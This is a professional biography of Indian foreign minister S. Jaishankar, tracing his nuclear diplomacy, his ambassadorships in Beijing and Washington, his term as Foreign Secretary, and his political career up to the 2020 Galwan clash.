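# S. Jaishankar: a professional biography

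## How did Jaishankar come to specialise in nuclear diplomacy?

Subrahmanyam Jaishankar was born in New Delhi on 9 January 1955. As of December 2026, he is India's External Affairs Minister, a post he has held since 30 May 2019 according to the Ministry of External Affairs' official biography, *Dr. Subrahmanyam Jaishankar*. He belongs to Prime Minister Narendra Modi's Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) and represents the state of Gujarat in the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of parliament. Before entering politics, he spent about four decades in the Indian Foreign Service (IFS), the career service that staffs India's embassies and foreign ministry.

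Jaishankar has held two offices whose names are easily confused. The External Affairs Minister is a politician who sits in the cabinet, answers to parliament and heads the Ministry of External Affairs (MEA), as a foreign minister does elsewhere. The Foreign Secretary is the ministry's most senior civil servant, who runs it from day to day and reports to the minister. (In Britain, the Foreign Secretary is a politician.) Jaishankar was Foreign Secretary from January 2015 to January 2018 and became minister sixteen months later, the first former Foreign Secretary to head the ministry at cabinet rank.

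Jaishankar reached the top of the foreign service through the embassies in Beijing and Washington. His expertise in nuclear trade, which covers who may buy reactors and uranium, from whom, and on what conditions, predates both postings. He studied the subject at university, encountered it again as a junior official in the early 1980s, and negotiated over it in his early fifties. As minister, he has compared artificial intelligence with nuclear technology.

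### Father, university and the 1977 article

Jaishankar's interest in nuclear diplomacy probably came partly from his father, K. Subrahmanyam (1929–2011), a civil servant who became India's best-known strategic thinker. Subrahmanyam twice directed the Institute for Defence Studies and Analyses, a government-funded research institute in New Delhi, and argued for decades that India needed its own nuclear weapons because China had them and no outside power would reliably protect India. In 1999 he led the advisory board that drafted India's nuclear doctrine. The evidence that he influenced his son's writing on nuclear diplomacy is mostly that they worked on the same subject.

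Jaishankar took his first degree in chemistry at St. Stephen's College, Delhi, then moved to Jawaharlal Nehru University (JNU) for a master's in political science, followed by an MPhil, a research degree between a master's and a doctorate. JNU's *MPhil Degrees Awarded till March 2014* (2014) lists his dissertation as "The Nuclear Factor in Post-War Diplomacy", supervised by Satish Kumar and dated 1977. The topic was not unusual at JNU, where seven of the 17 MPhils listed under Diplomacy and Disarmament for 1974 to 1978 dealt with nuclear questions or disarmament. Most of those seven students worked under T. T. Poulose, the department's specialist on proliferation. Kumar's students tended to write about how states conduct diplomacy, and the title of Jaishankar's dissertation fits that pattern.

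Jaishankar's official biography credits him with a PhD in international relations from Jawaharlal Nehru University. However, *PhD Degrees Awarded*, the list kept by the university's centre that covers diplomacy and disarmament, has no entry for him and so doesn't provide his thesis's title, year or supervisor. This is weak evidence against the doctorate, because the university has other centres for international studies and old lists can be incomplete. He joined the IFS the same year he took the MPhil, so he probably finished the doctorate as a serving officer.

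In May 1974, when Jaishankar was a 19-year-old student, India exploded a nuclear device at Pokhran in the Rajasthan desert and called it a peaceful explosion. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes and that used American heavy water. The main exporters of nuclear technology responded by meeting in London to agree common conditions of sale, and this London Club grew into the Nuclear Suppliers Group. *India's Nuclear Situation* (2015), an article from the archive of the institute his father had directed, says that Indira Gandhi's government had hoped to use peaceful explosions as leverage in disarmament talks, but that by early 1976 the suppliers' restrictions on India's own programme were already weakening that leverage.

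Jaishankar's first known publication on the subject, "Nuclear Cartelisation: Theory and Practice", appeared on 14 May 1977 in the *Economic and Political Weekly*, an Indian journal of social science and politics. He wrote it with C. Raja Mohan, a contemporary at JNU who later became one of India's most widely read foreign policy columnists. Raja Mohan also holds a master's in nuclear physics, according to the Institute of South Asian Studies' *Chilamkuri Raja Mohan*. The paper's title applies the economic idea of a cartel, a group of sellers who agree on terms instead of competing, to the countries that sold reactors and fuel.

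Others were using the same word. *Nuclear proliferation. II. Monopoly or cartel*, a paper of the same decade, describes the difficulty facing sellers. More and more countries were exporting nuclear technology, and the 1973 oil crisis had made each of them keener for a share of the market. They competed partly by requiring weaker safeguards than their rivals. Even the United States had never been able to run a monopoly, so the remaining option was cooperation among exporters, and the dispute was over what form it should take. The better the exporters cooperated, the fewer alternative suppliers a buyer outside their group would have.

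Sarkar (2018) finds that both commerce and fear of the bomb shaped American policy after the Indian test, and rejects the view that Washington was simply retaliating. Some State Department officials wanted the United States to lead the reactor trade because the seller sets the controls, and a rival supplier might set looser ones. On that account, "cartel" fairly describes the method but leaves out much of the motive.

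### From Moscow to Prague

His first posting abroad was in Moscow, from 1979 to 1981, as third and then second secretary in the embassy's political section. The World Economic Forum's *Subrahmanyam Jaishankar* lists him as an undersecretary in Delhi from 1981 to 1985, dealing with the Americas and policy planning. He also worked as special assistant to the diplomat Gopalaswami Parthasarathy. He became involved with Tarapur through his work on the Americas.

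Tarapur is a power station on the coast north of Mumbai, with two reactors that General Electric built in the 1960s. Under a 1963 agreement, the United States was to supply their enriched uranium for thirty years. India's 1974 nuclear test made this supply awkward, and in 1978 Congress made it nearly impossible by requiring any country without recognised nuclear-weapon status to open all its nuclear facilities to international inspection before it could receive American fuel. India refused, arguing that a later American statute could not rewrite a contract already in force. Basu describes President Jimmy Carter and Prime Minister Morarji Desai discussing the new requirements on good personal terms that year, with Desai promising that India's reactors would never be used to make bombs, but the talks did not settle the dispute.

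The dispute was settled in 1982, when France took over as supplier and the existing inspections at Tarapur stayed in place. Neither Washington nor Delhi had to concede its legal point. Jaishankar belonged to the Indian team that worked this out. He was 27 and a junior official in the ministry, so his part cannot have been large, but he saw first-hand how an American domestic law could override a signed agreement. In 2007 he was among the Indian negotiators who were still trying to guard against that.

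His next postings had little to do with reactors. He handled political affairs at the embassy in Washington from 1985 to 1988, then went to Sri Lanka as first secretary and political adviser to the Indian Peace Keeping Force. India had sent the force in 1987 to supervise a settlement between the Sri Lankan government and Tamil separatists, but it ended up fighting the separatists until it withdrew in 1990. He was commercial counsellor in Budapest from 1990 to 1993, while Hungary was leaving the Soviet trading system. He then returned to India to run the ministry's East Europe desk, and later served as press secretary and speechwriter to President Shankar Dayal Sharma.

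Jaishankar dealt with nuclear questions again in Tokyo, where he was deputy chief of mission from 1996 to 2000. In May 1998 India tested nuclear devices again, five this time, and declared itself a nuclear-weapon state. Japan, the only country to have suffered nuclear attack and India's largest aid donor, froze new loans and most grants. Jaishankar spent his last two years there explaining the tests to perhaps the least sympathetic audience India faced. Relations recovered slowly, and the turning point was Prime Minister Yoshiro Mori's visit to India in August 2000. Jaishankar's next post, in Prague, was his first as ambassador.

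Sources disagree about some of these dates. India's Ministry of External Affairs dates his Prague posting from 2000 to 2004, while other lists start it in January 2001, probably because one counts from appointment and the other from arrival. The start of his next ambassadorial post, in Singapore, matters more. Some lists give 1 January 2007, but he was still speaking for the Indian government on the nuclear deal at a Washington conference that June, so mid-2007 or later is more plausible.

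### The civil nuclear agreement

In 2004 he returned to Delhi as joint secretary (Americas), a post a few ranks below the Foreign Secretary, and headed the ministry's division that handled the United States.

India was by then short of uranium and largely cut off from foreign reactors. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognises only the five countries that tested before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states. India had tested too late to qualify, and it would not join as a non-nuclear state because that would have meant giving up its weapons. American law barred nuclear exports to such a state, and since 1992 the Suppliers Group had applied much the same rule to other exporting countries. India could therefore buy almost no nuclear fuel or equipment abroad unless the United States changed its law and the group changed its guidelines.

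President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed to attempt both in a joint statement on 18 July 2005. Bush promised to ask Congress to amend the law, to press other suppliers to relax their rules, and to give early consideration to supplying fuel for Tarapur, which was running low again. Singh promised to separate India's civil nuclear facilities from its military ones and to place the civil ones under International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspection. India would also continue its voluntary moratorium on testing, tighten its export controls, withhold enrichment and reprocessing technology from countries that lacked it, and support talks on a treaty to end production of material for bombs. It did not have to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty or stop making nuclear weapons.

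American critics thought this a poor exchange because it rewarded a country for staying outside the treaty. They also argued that it might indirectly help the weapons programme, since imported fuel for power stations would free scarce Indian uranium for bombs. Jaishankar's father, K. Subrahmanyam, openly recommended this in *The Times of India* in December 2005, advising the government to declare as many power reactors civilian as it could, run them on foreign uranium and keep the domestic supply for weapons. Defenders of the deal answered that India would go on making weapons in any case, and that it was better to have inspectors in most of its reactors than in a few.

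India and the United States did not settle which reactors counted as civil until March 2006, when Bush visited New Delhi. India put 14 of its 22 power reactors, built or under construction, on the civil list, to come under inspection in stages by 2014. It kept the other eight off the list, along with its fast breeder reactors, which produce plutonium as they run. Anil Kakodkar, the head of India's Atomic Energy Commission, had publicly insisted on excluding the breeders. In return for permanent inspections, India got American assurances about fuel, including help in building a reserve against another cut-off like the one at Tarapur.

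Many Indian scientists were still unhappy. In August 2006 a group of prominent retired scientists appealed to parliament against the deal. *Appeal On India-US Nuclear Deal* (2006), a post on the American blog Arms Control Wonk, reprinted their text. The post dismissed their reasoning but acknowledged that picking out flaws in the logic missed the point, because the statement was an appeal to sovereignty and would be effective as one.

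In December 2006 Congress passed the Hyde Act, which exempted India from the requirement to allow inspections of all its nuclear facilities. The exemption would lapse if India tested again. The two governments could now negotiate a 123 Agreement, the treaty that American law requires before any civil nuclear trade with another country. The talks stalled over reprocessing and testing. Reprocessing is the chemical separation of plutonium from spent fuel. India's long-term energy plans depend on it, but the plutonium can also be used in bombs, so Washington normally gives consent case by case. India wanted permanent consent in advance. On testing, American law calls for cooperation to end if the partner explodes a nuclear device, and for the United States to have the right to take back what it has supplied. India was willing to continue refraining from tests but not to sign a treaty that forbade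 them.

Under the text that negotiators finished in July 2007, India would build a new plant, under IAEA inspection, to reprocess foreign fuel. The United States consented in advance, subject to procedures that the two sides agreed on only in 2010. The text does not mention nuclear testing. Either side may end the agreement on a year's notice and ask for its goods back, but the two must first consult and consider whether a changed security environment or another country's actions led to the crisis. The drafting was broadly meant to let an Indian minister truthfully tell parliament that India had accepted no test ban, and an American official truthfully tell Congress that the Hyde Act still applied. The BJP, then in opposition, argued that American law would prevail in practice and voted against the government in a confidence vote over the deal in July 2008, which the government survived.

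The remaining steps took just over two months. The IAEA's board approved the inspection agreement on 1 August 2008. The Suppliers Group, the cartel in the title of the 1977 article, decides by consensus. It met twice in Vienna before Austria, Ireland, New Zealand and a few other doubters gave way, and it granted India a waiver on 6 September. Congress then approved the 123 Agreement, and the two foreign ministers signed it in Washington on 10 October. In *Taking stock*, Ghoshroy (2016) writes that the deal ended a 34-year ban on nuclear trade with India, and calls it a watershed in US-India relations, which had been lukewarm at best during the Cold War.

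### Was he the deal's architect?

*India Today* called him that in a headline on the day he retired in January 2018, and people still use the label. It describes his role in some stages of the deal much better than in others.

Jaishankar's best claim to expertise in nuclear diplomacy is the 123 Agreement. He led the Indian team in the 2006 and 2007 negotiations, which produced the formulas on reprocessing and testing. He also defended the result in public at the Carnegie Endowment's non-proliferation conference, the event that complicates the Singapore dates. Many of the deal's critics were there, and Rediff, an Indian news site, reported India's position under a headline saying that the deal was not an arms control agreement. The argument had substance, because many of the American objections judged the deal by how far it limited India's arsenal, which India had never offered to limit.

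Even on the 123 text, though, more senior officials concluded the negotiations. M. K. Narayanan, the national security adviser, and Shivshankar Menon, by then Foreign Secretary, led the last round in Washington in July 2007, and Kakodkar was there to say what the scientists would accept. For technical work, the negotiators relied throughout on the Department of Atomic Energy, above all on R. B. Grover. D. B. Venkatesh Varma, another of the diplomats involved, also appears in Jawaharlal Nehru University's MPhil list, ten years after Jaishankar.

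Shyam Saran, then Foreign Secretary, deserves more of the credit for the July 2005 statement and the separation plan than Jaishankar, who worked under him on both. Saran's American counterpart was Nicholas Burns of the State Department. The decision to go ahead rested with political leaders, above Jaishankar's level of joint secretary. Condoleezza Rice, then Secretary of State, recalls in her memoirs that the July statement had all but collapsed the night before over the Indian scientists' doubts, and that she revived it by going to see Singh at his hotel in the morning. Singh later risked his government's survival over the deal.

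In the same years, Jaishankar's division also worked on a ten-year defence framework and an Open Skies agreement that freed air traffic between the two countries, both from 2005, on new dialogues on energy and the economy, and on the joint relief effort after the 2004 tsunami. He was one of the nuclear deal's principal negotiators and, for the bilateral treaty, probably the most important Indian one below the top rank. He joined a design that Bush, Singh and their closest advisers had chosen, and he left before the end, so "architect" overstates his role. Saran, as the prime minister's special envoy, toured the capitals of the Suppliers Group to win the waiver. When the group approved the waiver in September 2008, Jaishankar was High Commissioner in Singapore.

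## What did he do as an ambassador and as Foreign Secretary?

From 2007 Jaishankar headed India's missions in Singapore, Beijing and Washington in turn. In Singapore his title was High Commissioner, the name Commonwealth countries use for their ambassadors to one another. He helped carry out the Comprehensive Economic Cooperation Agreement, a 2005 trade pact that expanded Indian business there. He also oversaw an arrangement under which Singapore, which has little land to train on, keeps some of its military equipment permanently in India.

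### Visas and maps in Beijing

Jaishankar became India's ambassador to China in mid-2009. Some lists give June as his arrival date, while *Jaishankar set to leave China after eventful tenure as envoy*, a Press Trust of India report in Business Standard, gives August. He stayed until December 2013, longer than any of his predecessors.

India and China fought a war in 1962 and have never agreed on a border. China claims Arunachal Pradesh, a state in India's north-east, and holds Aksai Chin, a high desert that India claims. The Line of Actual Control (LAC) separates the territory each side holds, but nobody has marked it on the ground, and in places the two armies disagree about where it runs.

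As Jaishankar arrived, it emerged that China was issuing visas to residents of Jammu and Kashmir on loose sheets stapled into their passports, while other Indians got standard visas. Pakistan, China's close partner, also claims Kashmir, and India took the stapled visas to mean that China did not quite regard people from the state as Indian citizens.

In August 2010 the dispute spread to the military when China refused to receive Lieutenant General B. S. Jaswal, whose Northern Command covered Kashmir, as part of a military delegation. The Indian daily The Hindu reported that India suspended defence exchanges and turned away three Chinese officers, two of whom were due to attend a course. The suspension came after Jaishankar briefed the cabinet's security committee. Indian officials found the refusal odd because China had earlier hosted the head of the Eastern Command, whose area includes land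 that China claims.

The exchanges resumed after Manmohan Singh met President Hu Jintao at Sanya, in southern China, in April 2011. Later that year an eight-member Indian delegation, led by a major general from the Northern Command, went to China. Jaswal never made the trip, but India had established that an officer from Kashmir could lead one.

The end of the stapled visas is harder to date. Biographical accounts often credit Jaishankar with negotiating it in 2010. Tuteja (2011), in *India, China to resume defence drills*, reported that Beijing had quietly dropped the practice after Premier Wen Jiabao's visit to India in December 2010, and that India still expected a public announcement. But the Ministry of External Affairs' *Stapled Visa by China* (2011), an August answer to parliament, describes China as still issuing them to Kashmiris. IDSA's *India-China relations*, a 2014 commentary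 from the institute that Jaishankar's father once directed, found no case involving a Kashmir resident since April 2011. China probably stopped issuing them to Kashmiris without formally changing its policy, and the ministry was probably unwilling to call the matter closed until China did. Residents of Arunachal Pradesh kept getting stapled visas throughout, so at best Jaishankar ended the practice only for Kashmiris.

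In 2012, India and China disputed a map in China's new electronic passports. The watermarked map showed Arunachal Pradesh and Aksai Chin as Chinese. An Indian official who put a visa in such a passport might seem to accept the map, so Jaishankar had the embassy stamp the visas with a map that showed both territories as Indian. Salman Khurshid, then foreign minister, called the Chinese map "unacceptable", according to the Inquirer's *India says China’s new passport maps unacceptable* (2012). Neither side gave way, so travellers carried both maps in their passports.

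Jaishankar had also wanted to put business at the centre of relations with China, but he achieved less there. Trade passed $74 billion in 2011, but India's deficit was more than $30 billion and, as The Hindu noted when he left, still growing. Indian companies had made no tangible progress on access to the Chinese market. Investment went somewhat better and included a $400 million Chinese plant in Gujarat, which Modi then governed.

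### Who ended the Depsang standoff?

On 15 April 2013 a Chinese patrol entered the Depsang plains, at the northern end of Ladakh, and stayed. According to Joshi's *4 tents, 9 men, one dog*, the Indian and Chinese versions of the line there were 10 to 15 km apart, and by agreement neither army camped or built anything in between. The patrol pitched its tents 19 km inside the line as India drew it. Joshi counts some nine men, while Mehta (2023), in *Impasse at the LAC*, gives about fifty. The camp was small either way, but it stood at a bottleneck on India's patrol routes and could block Indian troops from much of an area of about 900 square kilometres. India set up its own tents a few hundred metres away.

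Both sides withdrew on 5 May, and neither has published the terms. Mehta, who relies partly on a book by the journalist Shishir Gupta, gives the fullest account of what Jaishankar did. The Chinese foreign ministry's head of boundary affairs reportedly complained to him about a tin shed that the Indian army had put up at Chumar, well to the south, to watch Chinese movements. The official also insisted that the tents at Depsang were on Chinese soil. Jaishankar answered that China had unilaterally changed the position on the ground with its troops, tents, dogs and vehicles.

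Both governments praised him for this. Manmohan Singh credited him with deft handling of the crisis. China's defence minister, General Chang Wanquan, departed from his script at a later meeting to single him out, saying he spoke "like a soldier more than a diplomat", according to an official who was in the room.

Other accounts give other people most of the credit for the settlement. Ministry sources told The Hindu at the time that Ranjan Mathai, then Foreign Secretary, had led the effort, with Jaishankar in daily contact with the Chinese foreign ministry. The Press Trust of India report on his departure mentions his "stern message" but attributes the settlement to political intervention from the top. Shivshankar Menon, who was national security adviser in 2013, told The Hindu in 2020 that India had refused to negotiate until the Chinese went back, and had stopped discussing a planned visit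 by the new premier, Li Keqiang. Some biographies present the threat to call off the visit as Jaishankar's own. An ambassador cannot call off a premier's visit on his own authority, so Delhi more likely chose the threat and he conveyed it, evidently with some force.

Reports differ on what India gave in return. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, reported that India had promised to suspend work on bunkers at Chumar. A defence official said this was not a concession because both countries had already agreed not to build in disputed areas. Government sources told the magazine Frontline that the army had taken down the tin structure but that India had conceded nothing else. An officer of the Northern Command said in The Peninsula, a Qatari newspaper, that the army had dismantled the bunkers because China demanded it. These accounts are hard to reconcile with Menon's, and they agree enough about Chumar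 that India probably did make a small concession there.

In October 2013 the two governments signed a Border Defence Cooperation Agreement, which set up more regular meetings between commanders and barred patrols from tailing each other. It did not settle where the line ran. Eleven months later, Chinese troops were building a road at Chumar while President Xi Jinping was visiting India.

### Washington, 2013–15

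Jaishankar had already been passed over for Foreign Secretary once, when Mathai's term ended in 2013. Manmohan Singh wanted him, but the post went to Sujatha Singh, who was senior to him. Officials from the prime minister's office of the time told The Hindu that seniority was the main reason. The Financial Express' *Modi tightens grip over foreign policy, BJP* (2015) attributes the choice to Sonia Gandhi, the president of the governing Congress party. Both explanations may be true, since the party had some reason to avoid passing over senior officers again. Several diplomats had quit in protest in 2006, when Manmohan Singh promoted Menon over about a dozen more senior officers.

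Jaishankar went to Washington instead, taking charge as ambassador on 23 December 2013, during a diplomatic crisis. Eleven days earlier, American officers had arrested Devyani Khobragade, India's deputy consul-general in New York, on charges of visa fraud and underpaying her housekeeper. They handcuffed and strip-searched her. The US Marshals Service called this routine, but many Indians saw it as a national humiliation. India cut the privileges of American diplomats in Delhi and ordered the US embassy to close its club for expatriates. Two senior American officials postponed visits.

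The solution relied on the fact that accredited diplomats have full immunity, while consular officers are immune only for their official acts. India moved Khobragade to its mission at the United Nations, and the State Department granted her full immunity, asked India to waive it, and told her to leave when India refused. Hurriyet Daily News' *Indian envoy leaves US as diplomatic row eases*, a Reuters report, says all this happened within about a day. A grand jury indicted her on 9 January 2014, and she was home on the 10th. The charges remained pending, according to a letter from the prosecutor to the judge quoted by KALW (2014), a San Francisco radio station. Jaishankar, who had been in the country for less than three weeks, helped negotiate her departure.

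On 29 January he gave his first public speech in the post, at the Carnegie Endowment, which the embassy published as *Speech by Ambassador Dr. S. Jaishankar on U.S.- India Relations* (2014). He argued that the strategy behind the relationship was sound but that it had a "problem of sentiment", with two main causes. The first was that success had ended what he called the courtship. Each government department now dealt separately with its counterpart, so nobody could make allowances in one area in the hope of gains in another, and single disputes came to dominate. The second was that the 2008 financial crisis had turned attention from geopolitics to taxes, patents, visas and market access.

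He accepted some of the Americans' complaints. The nuclear deal had brought US companies little business, because Indian law exposed suppliers to liability for accidents, but he thought its indirect benefits far outweighed the direct ones. He was less accommodating about India's decision to buy fighter aircraft elsewhere, and remarked that a sense of entitlement was the customer's prerogative. He referred to the Khobragade episode without naming her, saying only that it should never have happened and calling for greater sensitivity. His diagnosis was shrewd but also convenient for an Indian ambassador, because it treated disagreements over Indian policy largely as problems of mood and of maintaining the relationship.

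The mood changed quickly after Narendra Modi won the general election in May 2014. The United States had denied Modi a visa in 2005 over the 2002 riots in Gujarat, where he was chief minister, so his summit visit that September also rehabilitated him. The main event was a rally of Indian Americans at Madison Square Garden in New York. Varadarajan (2015), in *How Modi’s Trust was Won by Jaishankar*, writes that Modi set the broad outline and left the organising to Jaishankar. Jaishankar also reportedly advised Modi to avoid the phrases "Make in India" and "Asian Century" because they would grate on Americans. Modi reportedly took this well, at a time when he was snubbing advice from other diplomats. President Barack Obama came to Delhi as chief guest at India's Republic Day parade in January 2015.

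### The removal of Sujatha Singh

Obama left on 27 January. The next day a cabinet committee chaired by Modi cut short Sujatha Singh's term as Foreign Secretary, which had about seven months left, and appointed Jaishankar. He had just turned 60 and was due to retire on 31 January.

The government publicly defended the appointment mostly by pointing to Jaishankar's approaching retirement. Sushma Swaraj, then External Affairs Minister, said that the government wanted him and had to appoint him before he retired. Neelam Deo, a former ambassador, told HuffPost India (2015) that he could not have taken the post once retired. A BJP spokesman denied any political motive and said that every government was entitled to change its officers. Officials told The Hindu that Modi had admired Jaishankar's handling of the American visit. The deadline explains why the government acted in January rather than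 August, when Singh would have finished, but not what was wrong with Singh, and the government never gave an official reason for replacing him.

Singh gave her account in television interviews that week. Madhyamam's *Reputation tarnished by low and dirty stories, says Sujatha Singh* reports that she had repeatedly asked for one-to-one meetings with Modi without getting one, and that someone had asked her some weeks earlier whether she would be interested in another post. Swaraj gave her the news at two in the afternoon on the 28th. Singh was already thinking of writing a letter of early retirement. According to The Caravan's *Modi’s Messenger* (2023), she wrote that she was leaving "as instructed by the Prime Minister", and his office phoned to ask her to remove the phrase. She refused because she was not leaving voluntarily.

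Critics of Singh's dismissal objected that governments did not normally cut a Foreign Secretary's term short, but hardly anyone argued that it was unlawful. As Varadarajan explains, a 2010 rule gave Foreign Secretaries a two-year term whatever their age, but let the government shorten it in the public interest. The nearest precedent was in 1987, when Rajiv Gandhi announced at a press conference that there would soon be a new Foreign Secretary, and A. P. Venkateswaran resigned. Congress called Singh's removal "sudden and summary" and pointed out that Modi had recently dismissed the heads of the defence research organisation and of the force that guards prime ministers. If officials can lose a fixed term when the prime minister disapproves of them, they have less reason to give unwelcome advice.

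Within the ministry the reaction was milder than in 2006. Business Standard's *Bureaucracy disconcerted at Sujatha Singh's dismissal* reports that the way she was dismissed shocked officials across the civil service, but that few diplomats regretted her going, because Modi's office had kept her out of so much that her backing was of little use. Varadarajan thought Jaishankar an excellent choice and the treatment of Singh an injustice, and both judgments seem about right. He also expected Jaishankar to be the most powerful diplomat in decades, because Modi dealt directly with officials and Swaraj had unusually little influence for a foreign minister. Swaraj insisted that she had been "very much part of the decision", although she did not sit on the committee that made it.

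Jaishankar's two years were to end in January 2017. The government extended his term by a year.

### Nepal, the Suppliers Group and Doklam

His first serious trouble in the job came from Nepal. In September 2015, five months after an earthquake that killed nearly 9,000 people, Nepal's constituent assembly approved a new constitution. Madhesi and Tharu groups in the southern plains, many of whom have close family and cultural ties to India, objected that the new provincial boundaries and rules on representation would leave them outvoted by people from the hills. More than 40 people died in the protests. Modi sent Jaishankar to Kathmandu as his special envoy on 18 September, two days before the constitution was to take effect, to urge the main parties to settle with the protesters first. The parties went ahead on schedule, and India pointedly "noted" the constitution without welcoming it.

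Within days, lorries stopped crossing from India. Nepal, which is landlocked and bought all its fuel from India, ran short of petrol, cooking gas and medicines for more than four months. Nepal's government called this an undeclared blockade. India denied imposing one and said that Madhesi protesters on the Nepali side were blocking the road and frightening drivers. Protesters did occupy the main crossing, at Birgunj, but supplies also slowed at crossings without a sit-in, which is the strongest evidence against India's explanation.

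Nepali analysts have called Jaishankar the blockade's "original planner". The public evidence shows only that he delivered a warning and that shortages followed. No published order links him to the halting of lorries, and a decision of that size would have been Modi's. Many Nepalis also resented his visit, which they saw as a foreign official's last-minute attempt to stop an elected assembly. The policy backfired. Nepal made some amendments in January 2016, but K. P. Oli, who had become prime minister during the shortages, gained popularity by standing up to India, and that March he signed an agreement with Beijing on transit through Chinese ports.

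In 2016 India applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The 2008 waiver already let it buy reactors and fuel, so membership would mainly have given it a say in the group's rules and protection against later changes to them. Modi lobbied for the application on foreign trips, and Jaishankar went to Seoul in June to make India's case on the sidelines of the group's annual meeting. The United States supported India, but admission, like the waiver, required consensus, and China objected. China argued that members must have signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, or that the group should first agree on common criteria for countries that had not, which would also have brought Pakistan's rival application into consideration. Several other governments, reportedly including some that had held out in 2008, also wanted criteria first.

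The meeting ended without admitting India. The ministry blamed procedural hurdles raised by "one country", meaning China, which was accurate but incomplete. The more serious criticism in India was that China's position had been plain for months, and that such a public campaign had turned a predictable refusal into a defeat for the prime minister. A few days later Jaishankar signed the papers for India's entry to the Missile Technology Control Regime, a similar group for missile exports, where China could not object because it is not a member.

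India faced China again at Doklam, a plateau that both China and Bhutan claim, close to where their borders meet India's. In June 2017 Chinese soldiers began to extend a road across it, and Indian troops crossed into Doklam and stopped them. India justified this partly by citing Bhutan's interests, but it was also worried about the Siliguri corridor, the narrow strip of land to the south that joins its north-eastern states to the rest of the country. China replied that India had no claim to Doklam and must leave before any talks. The standoff lasted 73 days, according to Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation.

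Jaishankar spoke calmly about the dispute in public. In a speech in Singapore that July, he said the two countries had handled border incidents before and he saw no reason why they could not handle this one. Ajit Doval, the national security adviser, and Vijay Gokhale, the ambassador in Beijing, did much of the direct negotiating, while Jaishankar directed the diplomatic side from Delhi. As at Depsang, a scheduled diplomatic event helped. Xi was to host Modi and other leaders at a summit in Xiamen in early September, and on 28 August the two governments announced that they were disengaging.

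Again they published no terms. Indian troops withdrew, and the Chinese did not extend the road at that spot. Satellite images later showed new Chinese roads and military positions elsewhere on the plateau, so India had stopped one project but not China's consolidation there. Jaishankar retired five months later, and Gokhale succeeded him as Foreign Secretary.

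## How did a retired civil servant become foreign minister, and what is his record?

Tata Sons, the holding company of one of India's largest conglomerates, named Jaishankar president of global corporate affairs on 23 April 2018, less than three months after he retired (Tata Sons, 2018). He was to develop the group's international strategy, help Tata companies build their business abroad and oversee Tata Sons' foreign offices. He reported to the chairman, N. Chandrasekaran.

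Retired officials normally had to wait a year before taking commercial work. The wait had been two years until Modi's government halved it in December 2015, according to The Quint, an Indian news site. ThePrint, another news site, reported that Jaishankar wrote to Modi to ask for a waiver, and cited unnamed sources who said he got one. The Wire also says the government waived the rule. These reports are very probably right, because he could not properly have started work that spring without permission.

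The waiver drew limited criticism. ThePrint saw little conflict of interest, since Tata earns much of its revenue abroad and its success there also benefits India. But waiting periods exist mainly to stop officials from taking recent contacts and confidential knowledge to an employer, and that concern applies even if the employer's success benefits the country. The Wire points out that in 2017, while Jaishankar was Foreign Secretary, Tata agreed with the American arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin to build F-16 fighters in India if the government bought them. There is no public evidence that he worked on that project at Tata.

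### Minister first, member of parliament later

Modi won a second term in May 2019. Sushma Swaraj, who was in poor health, had not stood for re-election, and Jaishankar joined the cabinet on 30 May to replace her as foreign minister. He had never run for office, was not a member of parliament and did not formally join the BJP until late June.

The Indian constitution lets a minister serve for up to six consecutive months without a seat in parliament, so Jaishankar had until the end of November to find one. Two of Gujarat's seats in the Rajya Sabha were vacant because Amit Shah and Smriti Irani, both senior BJP ministers, had moved to the lower house. Members of the state assembly fill such seats, and on 5 July they elected Jaishankar by 104 votes to his Congress opponent's 70, as Rediff's *Jaishankar, another BJP nominee win RS bypoll from Gujarat* (2019) reports.

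Congress objected to the Election Commission's decision to hold a separate ballot for each seat. A candidate needed half the votes in each ballot, so the BJP could win both seats with its assembly majority. In a single ballot for both seats, a little over a third of the votes would have been enough, and Congress would probably have won one. The Supreme Court declined to intervene. The separate ballots most likely gained the BJP its second seat, but Jaishankar would most likely have been elected anyway, because the party could have won one seat under either system and was very unlikely to leave its foreign minister without a seat.

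He won a second term in July 2023 without a vote because the opposition put up no candidates, according to *Gujarat* (2023), a report by the state broadcaster's News On AIR. That term runs until August 2029. In June 2024 the BJP lost its majority and had to govern in coalition, but Modi kept the same ministers in the top four posts, including Jaishankar.

Jaishankar was the first former Foreign Secretary to become External Affairs Minister. Many reports in 2019 called him the first career diplomat in the post, including Udayavani's *Jaishankar becomes first career diplomat to be appointed EAM* (2019), a Press Trust of India story. But K. Natwar Singh, minister from May 2004 to November 2005, had spent about three decades in the foreign service before going into politics with Congress. He retired as a secretary in the ministry, one rank below Foreign Secretary. Business Standard's *List of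 External Affairs Ministers*, also from the agency, repeats the claim directly above a list that includes Singh.

Singh had also been a politician for twenty years by then, whereas Jaishankar joined the cabinet sixteen months after leaving the civil service. Deccan Herald (2024) reports that people largely considered him a political lightweight when he started. He had no voters or party faction of his own, and his position depended on Modi's confidence. Inside the ministry he was stronger than Swaraj, who had concentrated on helping Indians in trouble abroad while the Foreign Secretary ran policy. The Wire predicted that the minister would now overshadow the Foreign Secretary.

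Modi still makes the largest decisions. Questions of war and national security go to the Cabinet Committee on Security, which he chairs as prime minister. Jaishankar is one of its five members, but the committee does not publish its discussions, so his own role is easier to see in his negotiations and public arguments.

### Galwan and the border with China

In the spring of 2020 China moved large numbers of troops to the Line of Actual Control in eastern Ladakh and blocked Indian patrols in several places. On the night of 15 June soldiers from the two sides fought with clubs and stones in the Galwan valley. Twenty Indian soldiers died, the first deaths in combat on the border in 45 years. China later acknowledged four deaths among its own troops.

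Jaishankar telephoned Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, two days later. According to India's account of the call, he said that Chinese troops had tried to put up a structure on India's side of the line and that the violence was premeditated. On 19 June, Modi told opposition leaders that nobody had intruded into Indian territory. The two statements were hard to reconcile, and China could quote Modi's in its own defence, but Jaishankar never publicly contradicted him. The prime minister's office explained on 20 June that Modi had been describing the situation after Indian soldiers fought off the Chinese.

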